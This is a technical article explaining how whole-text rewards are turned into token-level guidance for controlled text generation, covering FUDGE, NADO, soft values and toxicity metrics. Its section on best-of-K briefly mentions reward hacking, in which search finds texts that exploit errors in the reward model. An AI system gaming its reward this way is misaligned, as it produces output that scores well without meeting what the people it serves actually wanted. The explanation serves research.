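# Turning whole-text rewards into token-by-token guidance for controlled text generation

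## Token probabilities and scores for finished texts

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model continue a prompt naturally while giving the text a chosen attribute, such as a formal tone or a certain length, or keeping it free of an unwanted one, such as toxicity. A classifier or reward model can often score the complete text for the attribute with a single number, the whole-text reward. But a language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it has to pick each token before the rest of the text exists. Guided decoding methods turn the whole-text reward into guidance at every step. They keep the weights of the original language model (the base model) fixed and use a second model (the guide) to adjust the probability of each next token.

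### From a prefix to the next token

A language model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

At each step the model processes the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far, and computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, so that the results add up to one:

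p(v | prefix) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sentence "Thank you for explaining all of this so patiently, you idiot" is polite until its last word. Suppose that every word is one token and that only three tokens can follow the second "you": "saint" with a logit of 2, "legend" with 1 and "idiot" with 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding a number b to a token's logit multiplies its exponential by e^b. Lowering the logit of "idiot" by 3 therefore cuts its probability from 9% to about 0.5%, and the probabilities of the other two words rise. Guided decoding consists of changes like this one, and the hard part is knowing which tokens to change and by how much.

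A decoding rule then picks a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, here "saint". Beam search tracks several partial texts and looks for a continuation with high overall probability. Neither suits open-ended writing well. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that beam search made GPT-2 Large, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, repeat itself endlessly. Drawing at random from the full distribution produced incoherent text. They blamed the distribution's "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often.

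Two common remedies cut off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. In the example, k = 2 and p = 0.9 both keep only "saint" and "legend", while p = 0.95 also keeps "idiot". A small k makes the text bland after prefixes where hundreds of tokens are reasonable, and a large k admits mistakes where only one or two are. Nucleus sampling adjusts the number of tokens it keeps to the shape of the distribution. A third control, temperature, is a constant that divides every logit before the softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "saint" to 87%.

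Truncation does not prevent toxicity, because an insult may well be the most likely token after a hostile prompt. But it does affect guided decoding, because a guide usually rescores only a limited set of candidates, often the k most likely tokens under the base model. A token outside that set cannot be chosen, however high the guide would score it.

### What a classifier and a reward model return

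A classifier typically returns a number between 0 and 1 for a label such as "toxic". The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the number. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treated it as a probability, on the grounds that Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text, unlike any real body of comments. They say a score of 0.8 does not correspond to how common, severe or widely recognised the toxicity is.

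Reward models usually learn from comparisons. People see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher number. The usual architecture, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one scalar. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which only the difference between two rewards counts:

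P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If text A scores 1 point higher than text B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 points. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reward models correctly predicted only 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had not been trained on.

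This training gives rewards no natural zero. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, and it wouldn't affect guided decoding either, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the softmax. The scale causes more trouble. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether rewards learned from comparisons carry any meaningful information beyond the ordering of responses. Doubling every reward doesn't change which of five texts is best, but if the rewards are added to logits, it doubles their effect on those logits. Guided decoding therefore needs a guidance weight, a number that multiplies the guide's signal before it is added to the logits, and users generally have to find a good value by trial.

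### One score for a hundred tokens

If a 100-token text gets a toxicity score of 0.9, that single number doesn't show how much each token contributed. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) writes the standard arrangement as a formula in which the reward is zero at every position before the last, and the whole score R(y) arrives at the last position, T. In the example sentence, the score comes after "idiot" and applies as much to "Thank" as to "idiot".

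Researchers who train language models with rewards call this the credit assignment problem. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. A training method that spreads its rewards evenly credits the entire query, including the wrong column, because the credit from other rewards outweighs the penalty. Zhang's survey of the problem, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes giving every token the same credit as a crude approximation that still works for shorter texts. Training can average out such errors over many samples, but a guide's output has to be usable immediately for one particular prefix.

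A token's credit also depends on what the alternative was. Zhang defines credit as the difference in expected reward between the chosen token and another token put in the same place, with the text continued under the same conditions. By this definition, "idiot" gets most of the blame, since "saint" in the same place would have produced a friendly sentence. The "you" before it gets some of the blame too, because it is harmless in itself but allows an insult to follow. If the model had written a full stop after "patiently" instead, the sentence would have ended politely.

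An ordinary classifier misses this because it scores an unfinished text as if it were finished. For example, it might give 0.9 to the sentence with "idiot", 0.05 to each of the two friendly versions, and 0.05 to the prefix that stops at "you". With the probabilities above, the average score of the finished sentence is 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 0.13. Guidance requires a score for the prefix that is close to this average. A score that forecasts the whole-text reward from an unfinished text is called a prefix score, and the average itself is known as the value function. Whole-text rewards can be converted exactly into token probabilities, but this requires averaging over every possible completion, and real texts have far more than three possible completions.

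### How researchers measure the result

Guidance can fail by leaving the attribute unchanged or by spoiling the text, so evaluations report several numbers side by side.

**Perplexity** stands in for fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁ … x_t₋₁))

A perplexity of 25 means that the tokens were, on average, as surprising as a draw from 25 equally likely options. The model that computes perplexity is normally not the one that wrote the text. Lower perplexity is not always better. Holtzman and colleagues point out that repetitive text has very low perplexity, and they take the perplexity of human writing as the target.

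**Distinct n-grams** (Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3) measure diversity by counting the different single words, word pairs and word triples in the generated text and dividing each count by the text's length. The pool of text varies between papers. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) counted across all samples for a task, whereas *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) counted within the 25 continuations of each prompt, so their values are not comparable.

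**Average maximum toxicity** comes from RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset of Gehman and colleagues. They took about 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity range, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves, about 12 tokens long on average, serve as prompts. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. A companion measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

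Both measures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce the 0.48, so that figure does not mean that half of GPT-2's output was toxic.

These numbers also depend on when they were computed, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version and found a net 49% fewer toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. Toxicity figures are therefore safest to compare within a single paper. Nobody will be able to recompute them after the service shuts down on December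 31, 2026, the date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

**KL divergence** measures how far guidance has moved the model from where it started. For a guided distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ_v q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Lowering the logit of "idiot" by 3 in the example gives a KL divergence of about 0.075, using natural logarithms. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each step. A small total suggests that the base model has kept most of its abilities, which is why many papers plot reward against KL divergence instead of reporting reward alone.

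### Other ways to use the same score

Guided decoding competes with simpler and older uses of a whole-text reward.

Fine-tuning changes the language model's weights. The InstructGPT researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the score from a reward model, with a KL penalty at every token to keep the new model close to the original. Their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on selected text can also work. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents, which lowered its average maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.51 to 0.37. But each new attribute requires more training, and the developer needs access to the weights.

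Best-of-K does not change the base model's weights. The base model writes K complete texts, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the text with the highest score. The reward model therefore scores only complete texts, as it was trained to do, and never prefixes. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence from the base model is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, a formula that earlier papers had mistaken for the exact value. This bound is 0.64 for K = 4 and 3.6 for K = 100. They also showed that the selected text can beat an ordinary sample at most K/(K + 1) of the time, or 80% for K = 4. Best-of-K is still widely used and is a hard baseline to beat. Its known weakness at large K is reward hacking. Sriraman and Block explain that the search begins to find texts that exploit errors in the reward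 model.

Best-of-K also depends on the base model writing something suitable reasonably often. If 9% of drafts end in an insult, the chance that four drafts all do is less than 1 in 10,000. Best-of-K helps less when the desired attribute is rare. Dathathri and colleagues had GPT-2 write several samples and kept the one their attribute model scored highest. For sentiment, human-rated success rose from 19.3% to 41.5%. For topics such as space or religion, which GPT-2 seldom raised unprompted, it rose only from 11.1% to 15.8%.

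Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) steers the base model as it writes. Before each token, PPLM passes the model's current state to a small classifier and computes the gradient, which is the direction to move the model's stored internal state to make the attribute more likely. It shifts the state in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, with a KL term to protect fluency. The base model then computes new logits from the altered state. With a single sample and no selection, this raised success on topics to 46.9%, while fluency ratings fell from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. The repeated gradient steps make PPLM many times slower than ordinary sampling.

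The evidence that PPLM reduces toxicity is mixed. Gehman and colleagues measured a drop in maximum toxicity from 0.51 to 0.32 on non-toxic prompts, but to save computation they drew 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM instead of 25, which tends to lower the maximum. Liu and colleagues, who retrained the classifier for the larger GPT-2 Large, found almost no effect, with scores of 0.520 for PPLM and 0.527 without guidance.

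Dathathri and colleagues also tested the more direct approach of reweighting the output probabilities, which did worse than PPLM, scoring 35.7% against 47.8% on topics. They concluded that changing the hidden state works better than changing the output distribution. However, the comparison was uneven because the PPLM figure includes picking the best of several samples. The reweighting baseline was also crude. For topics, it could only promote words from a fixed list and could not favour a token based on the text likely to follow it.

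## How a score for a whole text becomes a weight on each token

The exact conversion of a whole-text reward into token probabilities is easiest to derive for an attribute that a text either has or lacks, such as politeness.

### Attributes that a text has or lacks

Let a stand for "the finished text has the attribute". The base model supplies P(v | prefix), the probability that token v comes next. Guided decoding needs P(v | prefix, a), the probability of v among only those texts that turn out to have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

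P(v | prefix, a) = P(v | prefix) · P(a | prefix + v) / P(a | prefix)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the results to add up to one. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses this factorisation for decoding. For each candidate token, a classifier estimates the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next. This estimate is a prefix score, and the method multiplies the token's probability by it.

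The example sentence can end in "saint", "legend" or "idiot". Suppose the finished sentence counts as polite with probability 0.95 for either friendly word and 0.1 for the insult. Multiplying these by the base probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and rescaling gives about 72%, 27% and 1%. This lowers the logit of "idiot" by log(0.95/0.1), or 2.25, relative to the other two words.

The rule also affects the previous word, the second "you". Before rescaling, the three products add up to 0.87, which is the chance of a polite sentence once the model has written that "you". If the sentence ended after "patiently" instead, the chance would be 0.95. If the base model were equally likely to stop there or continue with "you", guidance would lower the probability of "you" from 50% to 48%. The drop is small because the base model rarely follows "you" with an insult.

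Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) reached the same rule from a different starting point in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*. They looked for the distribution closest to the base model that never produces a text without the attribute. Their solution multiplies each token's probability by the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it, which is Bayes' rule with the denominator written out. They also proved that no other set of next-token probabilities produces the same distribution over whole texts.

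Multiplying the classifier's log-probability by a constant guidance weight would strengthen the control, but Yang and Klein point out that the result would no longer follow from the Bayes' rule factorisation, and they left the weight out.

### Numerical rewards

A reward model's score is not a probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to it directly. One first has to choose a target, meaning a distribution over finished texts that guidance should reproduce. The usual choice is

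q(text) = p(text) · exp(λ · r(text)) / Z

where p is the base model, r is the whole-text reward, λ is the guidance weight and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two texts are equally likely under the base model and one scores a point higher, the target makes it e^λ times as likely as the other.

This target has the highest average reward of any distribution over whole texts, after subtracting 1/λ times the KL divergence from the base model. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this property as its reference point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually optimizes the same objective by changing the model's weights, so exact guidance would produce each text with the same probability as perfectly successful fine-tuning.

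The target gives probabilities for whole texts, and decoding needs them for single tokens. The target probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it:

q(prefix) = p(prefix) · Σ p(completion | prefix) · exp(λ · r(prefix + completion)) / Z

The sum is an average of exp(λ · r) over everything the base model might write next. Its logarithm, divided by λ to return to the units of the reward, is the soft value:

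S(prefix) = (1/λ) · log Σ p(completion | prefix) · exp(λ · r(prefix + completion))

The probability of the next token is q(prefix + v) divided by q(prefix). Z cancels, which leaves

q(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) · exp(λ · S(prefix + v)) / exp(λ · S(prefix))

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(λ · S) in place of the probability of success. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) derive both from one general result in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They multiply the base model's probability for a finished text by any non-negative score, then average that score over completions. If the score is the probability that the text has the attribute, the average is P(a | prefix). If the score is exp(λ · r), taking the logarithm of the average and then dividing by λ gives the soft value.

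Papers use different symbols for the guidance weight λ, and some use a symbol for its inverse instead. Rashid and colleagues write β for λ, as do Zhao and colleagues. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses β for 1/λ, so a larger β means weaker guidance. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses η for 1/λ.

The soft value lies between the average reward and the highest reward any completion could earn. It approaches the average as λ goes to zero and the maximum as λ grows. It gives high-reward completions more weight than their probability under the base model, because guidance will also apply to later tokens and make those completions more likely.

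A small example shows the effect. Suppose that the base model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Every text that begins with A earns a reward of 0.6. After B, one more token decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, and the base model is equally likely to write either. Let λ be 4. The soft value of A is simply 0.6. The soft value of B is

S(B) = ¼ · log(0.5 · e⁴ + 0.5 · e⁰) = ¼ · log 27.8 ≈ 0.83

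even though B's average reward is only 0.5. The two multipliers are e^(4 × 0.6) = 11.0 for A and 27.8 for B. Since the base probabilities are equal, B's guided probability is 27.8 / (11.0 + 27.8), or about 0.72.

### Guidance at every token

Taking logarithms of the token rule shows how much guidance changes each token's probability:

log(q(v | prefix) / p(v | prefix)) = λ · [S(prefix + v) − S(prefix)]

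The log-ratio of a token's guided probability to its base probability is λ times the change in soft value the token causes. A token becomes more likely if it raises the soft value, becomes less likely if it lowers it, and keeps its base probability if it leaves it unchanged. Zhang defines a token's credit in nearly the same way, but with the expected reward instead of the soft value.

For a finished text there is nothing left to average over, so its soft value is its reward. Adding up the log-ratios for all the tokens therefore cancels every intermediate soft value, and only the two ends remain:

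Σ_t log(q(x_t | prefix_t) / p(x_t | prefix_t)) = λ · [r(text) − S(prompt)]

In the example, the soft value of the prompt is 0.74. For the text that begins with B and earns a reward of 1, the soft value rises to 0.83 at B and to 1 at the next token. The log-ratios at these two tokens are 0.36 and 0.67. They add up to 1.03, which matches 4 × (1 − 0.74) apart from rounding. Guidance raises the probability of this text from 25% to about 70%. If the token after B leads to a reward of 0 instead, the soft value drops to 0 at that token, but the log-ratio at B is still 0.36.

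Researchers call such guidance dense because it provides a signal at every token. The signal divides up the final reward, measured relative to the reward expected from the prompt alone, and adds no new information about what people prefer. Rafailov and colleagues relate this to a 1999 reinforcement learning theorem, in which Ng and colleagues proved that adding the change in some function of the current state to the reward at each step leaves the best policy unchanged.

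Rafailov and colleagues also looked for this division of credit in a trained model. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts using direct preference optimization (DPO), a fine-tuning method that learns from comparisons between whole responses without a separate reward model. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios between the token probabilities of the trained model and those of its starting point changed mainly at the wrong tokens, although nobody had labelled individual tokens. They describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

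*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes a one-to-one match between next-token models and functions that score whole sequences. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore take full account of future reward without searching through possible endings while writing, as long as the guide supplies the right soft values.

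### The average reward as a substitute

Many guided decoding methods put the ordinary value function, the average reward under the base model, where the exact rule has the soft value. The best-known derivation comes from Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They set a separate objective for each prefix. If V is the value function and π is a candidate distribution for the next token, the objective is

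J(π) = λ · Σ_v π(v) · [V(prefix + v) − V(prefix)] − KL(π‖p)

The sum is the expected gain in average reward from drawing one token from π and then letting the base model write the rest. It is zero if π is the base model itself, because the average reward at a prefix equals the average over its possible next tokens. The KL term is the cost of moving away from the base model at this one step. Their Theorem 2.1 states that J has a unique maximum:

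π(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix) · exp(λ · V(prefix + v))

To prove this, let q̄ be the distribution on the right-hand side after rescaling. Combining the logarithms turns J(π) into −KL(π‖q̄) plus a term that does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = q̄, so q̄ is the best choice of π.

The theorem is correct for its objective, but that objective covers guidance for only the next token, as if the base model would then finish the text without help. In practice, the guide also adjusts the tokens that follow. The exact rule accounts for this and solves the objective for whole texts. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenwise formulation is more restrictive than the whole-text one.

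In the example, the average-reward rule gives A a multiplier of e^(4 × 0.6) = 11.0 and B a multiplier of e^(4 × 0.5) = 7.4, so A has a probability of about 0.60. If decoding reaches B, both rules assign a probability of 0.98 to the token that leads to a reward of 1, because at the last step the average and the soft value both equal the reward.

| | P(A) | P(B) | Average reward of the text | KL divergence from the base model |
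|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Exact rule | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Average-reward rule | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

The average-reward rule stays closer to the base model here, so a fair comparison uses the whole-text objective, reward minus KL/4, on which the exact rule scores 0.74 and the average-reward rule 0.69. Increasing the guidance weight λ doesn't close the gap. At λ = 20, the exact rule earns an average reward above 0.99, while the average-reward rule's average reward drops to 0.65 because it chooses A 88% of the time.

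Zhou and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example, in which one branch always earns 0.1 and the other earns 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. As λ grows, the average-reward rule always takes the safe branch and earns 0.1, while the exact rule takes the risky branch and earns 1. They also argue that the average-reward rule can end up further from the base model if the base model rarely takes the safe branch. But their formula for the exact rule's KL divergence counts only the choice of branch. Always finding the 5% path within the risky branch adds another log 20, or about 3, so the safe branch has to be very rare for the exact rule to stay closer to the base model.

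The two rules agree closely when λ is small, or when the prefix already determines most of the reward. They differ most when the final reward varies widely after some tokens but little after others.

This distinction is easy to miss in the literature. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) presents the average-reward rule as a closed-form solution to the KL-regularised problem, but Zhou and colleagues dispute that claim. The tokenwise formulation is still in use. *TokenRatio* (2026) applies it to training, with an objective for each prefix and values computed under the base model.

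### How much the choice of rule matters

Zhou and colleagues compared the rules on mathematics problems, using Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as the base model and a 1-billion-parameter version as the guide. On GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, Llama 3 solved 69.1% by itself, 77.8% with the average-reward rule and 78.4% with their method Q♯, which estimates the soft value. The KL divergence was 6.39 for the average-reward rule and 2.65 for Q♯. On MATH, which contains harder competition problems, the average-reward rule lowered accuracy from 25.4% to 24.9%, while Q♯ raised it to 27.1% with less than half the KL divergence of the average-reward rule.

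The difference in accuracy is too small to credit to the formula alone. Q♯ also trains its guide on a second round of text written under guidance, which added about one point in the researchers' own validation tests. On a path-finding puzzle, the two rules did about equally well. The difference in KL divergence is much larger, and the mathematics helps explain it.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both prefix quantities depend only on P, the probability that the base model will reach a correct answer from the prefix. The average reward is P, and the soft value is (1/λ) · log(1 − P + P · e^λ). Both increase with P, so the two rules rank tokens in the same order. But as λ grows, the exact rule approaches Bayes' rule, which gives a token with twice the chance of success twice the multiplier. Under the average-reward rule, the multiplier is e^(λP), so the ratio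 between two tokens' multipliers keeps growing with λ, and the probability of the token with the highest P approaches 1.

This limits how far the exact rule can move from the base model. For a problem that the base model solves half the time, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large λ is. The average-reward rule has no such limit. In tests on GSM8K, its KL divergence rose steeply as the guidance weight increased, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model. Q♯ was less sensitive to the weight.

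### Too many completions to average

Computing either prefix quantity exactly requires summing over every possible completion. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ completions of 20 tokens, and each additional token multiplies that number by 50,000. Rashid and colleagues write the exact token probability as a ratio of two such sums, each with a number of terms that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

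Sampling completions from the base model avoids the full sum but is still far too slow. If a guide considers 50 candidates at each of 100 positions and samples 20 completions per candidate, with an average length of 50 tokens, the base model has to generate 5 million tokens to produce a 100-token text.

The soft value is also harder to estimate from samples than the average reward, because rare, excellent completions can dominate it. For example, if 1% of the completions of a prefix earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and λ = 10, the soft value is 0.54. A sample of 20 completions has an 82% chance of including none of the good ones, in which case the estimate is 0. The same sample would underestimate the average reward by only 0.01.

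Practical methods therefore rely on a learned estimate, and they obtain it in different ways:

- FUDGE, NADO (the method of Meng and colleagues) and reward-augmented decoding (RAD) train a model on unfinished texts, using the score of the finished text as the label.
- Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, learns the value function and so aims at the average reward from the start.
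- GeDi and DExperts compare the probabilities that small language models give to a token in text with the attribute and in text without it.
- ARGS applies a reward model trained on complete texts directly to each prefix.
- Autoregressive reward models produce scores for all possible next tokens in a single pass.

Rafailov and colleagues explain why comparing two language models can guide text generation. If a small model has learned to maximise a reward while staying close to its original version, the log-ratio between the two versions is proportional to the rise in soft value for that reward. Adding this log-ratio to a larger model's logits transfers the guidance, but the soft values are still based on how the small model would finish the text.

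Applying an ordinary reward model to a prefix is less well justified. Rashid and colleagues prove that training on comparisons between complete texts does not constrain the scores of prefixes. A reward model could fit its training data perfectly and still return zero for every prefix, which would provide no guidance until the last token. Real reward models need not behave this way.

Errors in the estimate can accumulate over a text. Meng and colleagues prove that if a guide's estimated chance of success is always within a factor δ of the true one, the KL divergence between the exact distribution and the guided one is below (2L + 2) · log δ for a text of L tokens. With errors of up to 10% and 100 tokens, the bound is about 19, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. It falls to 2 · log δ, or about 0.19, if the guide is self-consistent, meaning that its estimate for each prefix equals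 the average of its estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. They therefore add a penalty for inconsistency to NADO's training.

Zhao and colleagues correct errors during decoding instead. Their method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, generates several texts in parallel. At intervals it copies the ones with promising prefix scores and drops others, and at the end it weights the finished texts by their actual scores. This final weighting makes the output approach the target distribution as the number of texts grows, even if the prefix scores are poor. Better prefix scores reduce the number of texts needed.

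## Classifiers trained on unfinished text: FUDGE, NADO and RAD

The most direct way to get a prefix score is to train the guide on prefixes, as FUDGE, NADO and RAD all do. They differ mainly in where their training texts come from and in how the score changes the token probabilities.

### How a final label teaches a forecast

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) starts with complete texts that each have a yes-or-no label, such as "formal". A text of 30 tokens yields 30 training examples, one for each prefix, all with the label of the complete text. If the training data contained both the friendly and the insulting version of the example sentence, the prefix "Thank you for" would appear once labeled "polite" and once labeled "impolite".

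These conflicting labels make the guide's score a forecast. Suppose that 1,000 training texts begin with the example sentence up to the second "you", and that 870 of them turn out to be polite. If the guide gives this prefix a score of f, the training loss for the prefix is

−870 · log f − 130 · log(1 − f)

The loss is lowest at f = 0.87, the share of the texts that ended politely. An ordinary classifier is trained only on complete texts, so it doesn't have to balance conflicting outcomes. In practice, a long prefix rarely occurs twice in the training data, so the guide has to generalise from similar prefixes.

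The 0.87 is an average over the continuations in the training data. Bayes' rule, which FUDGE uses for decoding, requires the average over the continuations the base model would write. The two averages are equal only if the training texts continue the prefix as the base model would.

### One decoding step

At each step, FUDGE takes the base model's 200 most likely tokens and appends each one separately to the prefix. The guide scores the 200 resulting prefixes. Following Bayes' rule, FUDGE then multiplies each token's base-model probability by the guide's score and rescales the products to sum to 1.

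Yang and Klein illustrate the step with a formality guide and candidate words such as "want" and "prefer". Say the base model gives "want" a probability of 40% and "prefer" 4%, and the guide puts the probability of a formal text at 20% after "want" and 80% after "prefer". The products are 0.08 and 0.032, so "want" goes from being 10 times as likely as "prefer" to 2.5 times as likely. Only the ratios between the guide's scores matter, so if every score were half what it should be, the rescaling would remove the error.

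The guide needs the same tokenisation as the base model, but it doesn't need access to the base model's weights or internal states. In most of the experiments, the guide was a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

### Couplets, topics and translations

Yang and Klein first tested FUDGE on poetry. They gave GPT2-Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence, and a rule-based program checked the result. Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and added up their log-probabilities during decoding.

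FUDGE succeeded on 44% of the couplets, compared with 21% for GPT2-Medium fine-tuned on the same task and none for PPLM or the unguided model. One of FUDGE's successful lines reads "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The word "clear" supplies the required rhyme with "fear", but without "pretty" it would have come two syllables too early. A guide that judged only the current state of the line would not have favored delaying the rhyme. The constraint reduced fluency, raising perplexity from 44.3 for the unguided model to 70.9. Shakespeare's own couplets scored 45%, mainly because the program rejects loose rhymes, archaic pronunciations and words missing from its dictionary.

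The guides learned from 10 million texts that GPT2-Medium wrote, and these contained almost no correct couplets. FUDGE still worked because each guide needed examples of only one property. The researchers suspect that PPLM failed because its classifiers use the base model's last hidden layer, from which metre and rhyme are hard to extract.

In the second experiment, the model continued 20 generic openings, such as "The issue focused on", on seven topics, each defined by a list of words. The guide estimated the probability that a given word would appear later in the text. The measure of success was the average number of different words that a text used from a second, held-out list of related words. FUDGE averaged 0.59 words per text, PPLM 0.48, the fine-tuned model 0.28 and the unguided model 0.22. FUDGE's advantage over PPLM was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

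The human ratings are clearer. Three people judged each of 420 pairs of texts. In the comparison with PPLM, they marked 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's as on topic, and rated fluency at 4.16 out of 5 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. PPLM had no reranking here, but it did when Dathathri and colleagues found it better than reweighting the output probabilities.

This experiment also shows the value of forecasting. A simpler baseline added a fixed bonus to the logit of every word on the topic list. It often repeated the listed words, and its fluency rating was 2.50, against 4.21 for FUDGE in the same comparison. FUDGE can also favour a word that leads towards the topic. On the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth, although "ship" was not on the list.

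The third experiment applied FUDGE to machine translation. The base model, Marian, translated transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into English, and the guide had to make the English more formal. The guide learned from labelled, human-written sentences about entertainment and music from Yahoo Answers. A separate classifier, trained on sentences about family and relationships, measured formality. BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100, measured whether the translations kept the original meaning. The references were fluent rewrites that the models had not seen in training.

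| Method | Formality | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Marian alone | 0.45 | 16.98 |
| Marian with FUDGE | 0.51 | 17.96 |
| Marian followed by a style-transfer model | 0.96 | 7.87 |

The style-transfer model rewrote finished translations and made them almost perfectly formal, but it lost much of the meaning. FUDGE preserved the meaning and changed little. Many of its edits only corrected capital letters or punctuation, although it also turned "Ah, in my, in England" into "Ah, in England". After the researchers fine-tuned Marian on the conversations, FUDGE raised formality from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU barely changed, from 22.03 to 22.18.

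### NADO: labels for the base model's own texts

NADO (NeurAlly-Decomposed Oracle) starts with an oracle, which is any procedure that labels a finished text yes or no, such as a program that checks for keywords or a classifier with a threshold. The oracle never has to score a prefix. The base model generates sample texts, the oracle labels them, and the guide learns to predict the label from every prefix. Training the guide therefore doesn't require collecting labelled texts, although a classifier used as the oracle needs its own training data.

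NADO applies Bayes' rule to the guide's estimates, so a token that doubles the text's chance of passing becomes twice as likely. Meng and colleagues also derived a version for when only a certain share of texts should pass. If the base model writes about sports 20% of the time and the user wants 80%, each sports text becomes four times as likely and every other text a quarter as likely. They tested only the version in which every text must pass.

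NADO's training also penalises the guide when its score for a prefix differs from the weighted average of its scores for the possible next tokens. In the example sentence, scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1 for the three possible last words imply a score of 0.87 for the prefix before them. If the guide gave this prefix 0.6 instead, the penalty would be the KL divergence between the two probabilities, which is about 0.18. In a keyword task, training without the penalty still produced texts with the right keywords, but their quality deteriorated when training continued for many rounds.

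Training is difficult if the base model's texts almost never pass, because nearly all the labels are then "no". NADO uses a partly trained guide to steer the sampling, which produces more passing texts. It then weights each text by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the steered one, which keeps the guide's target the same as if the base model had written the texts without steering.

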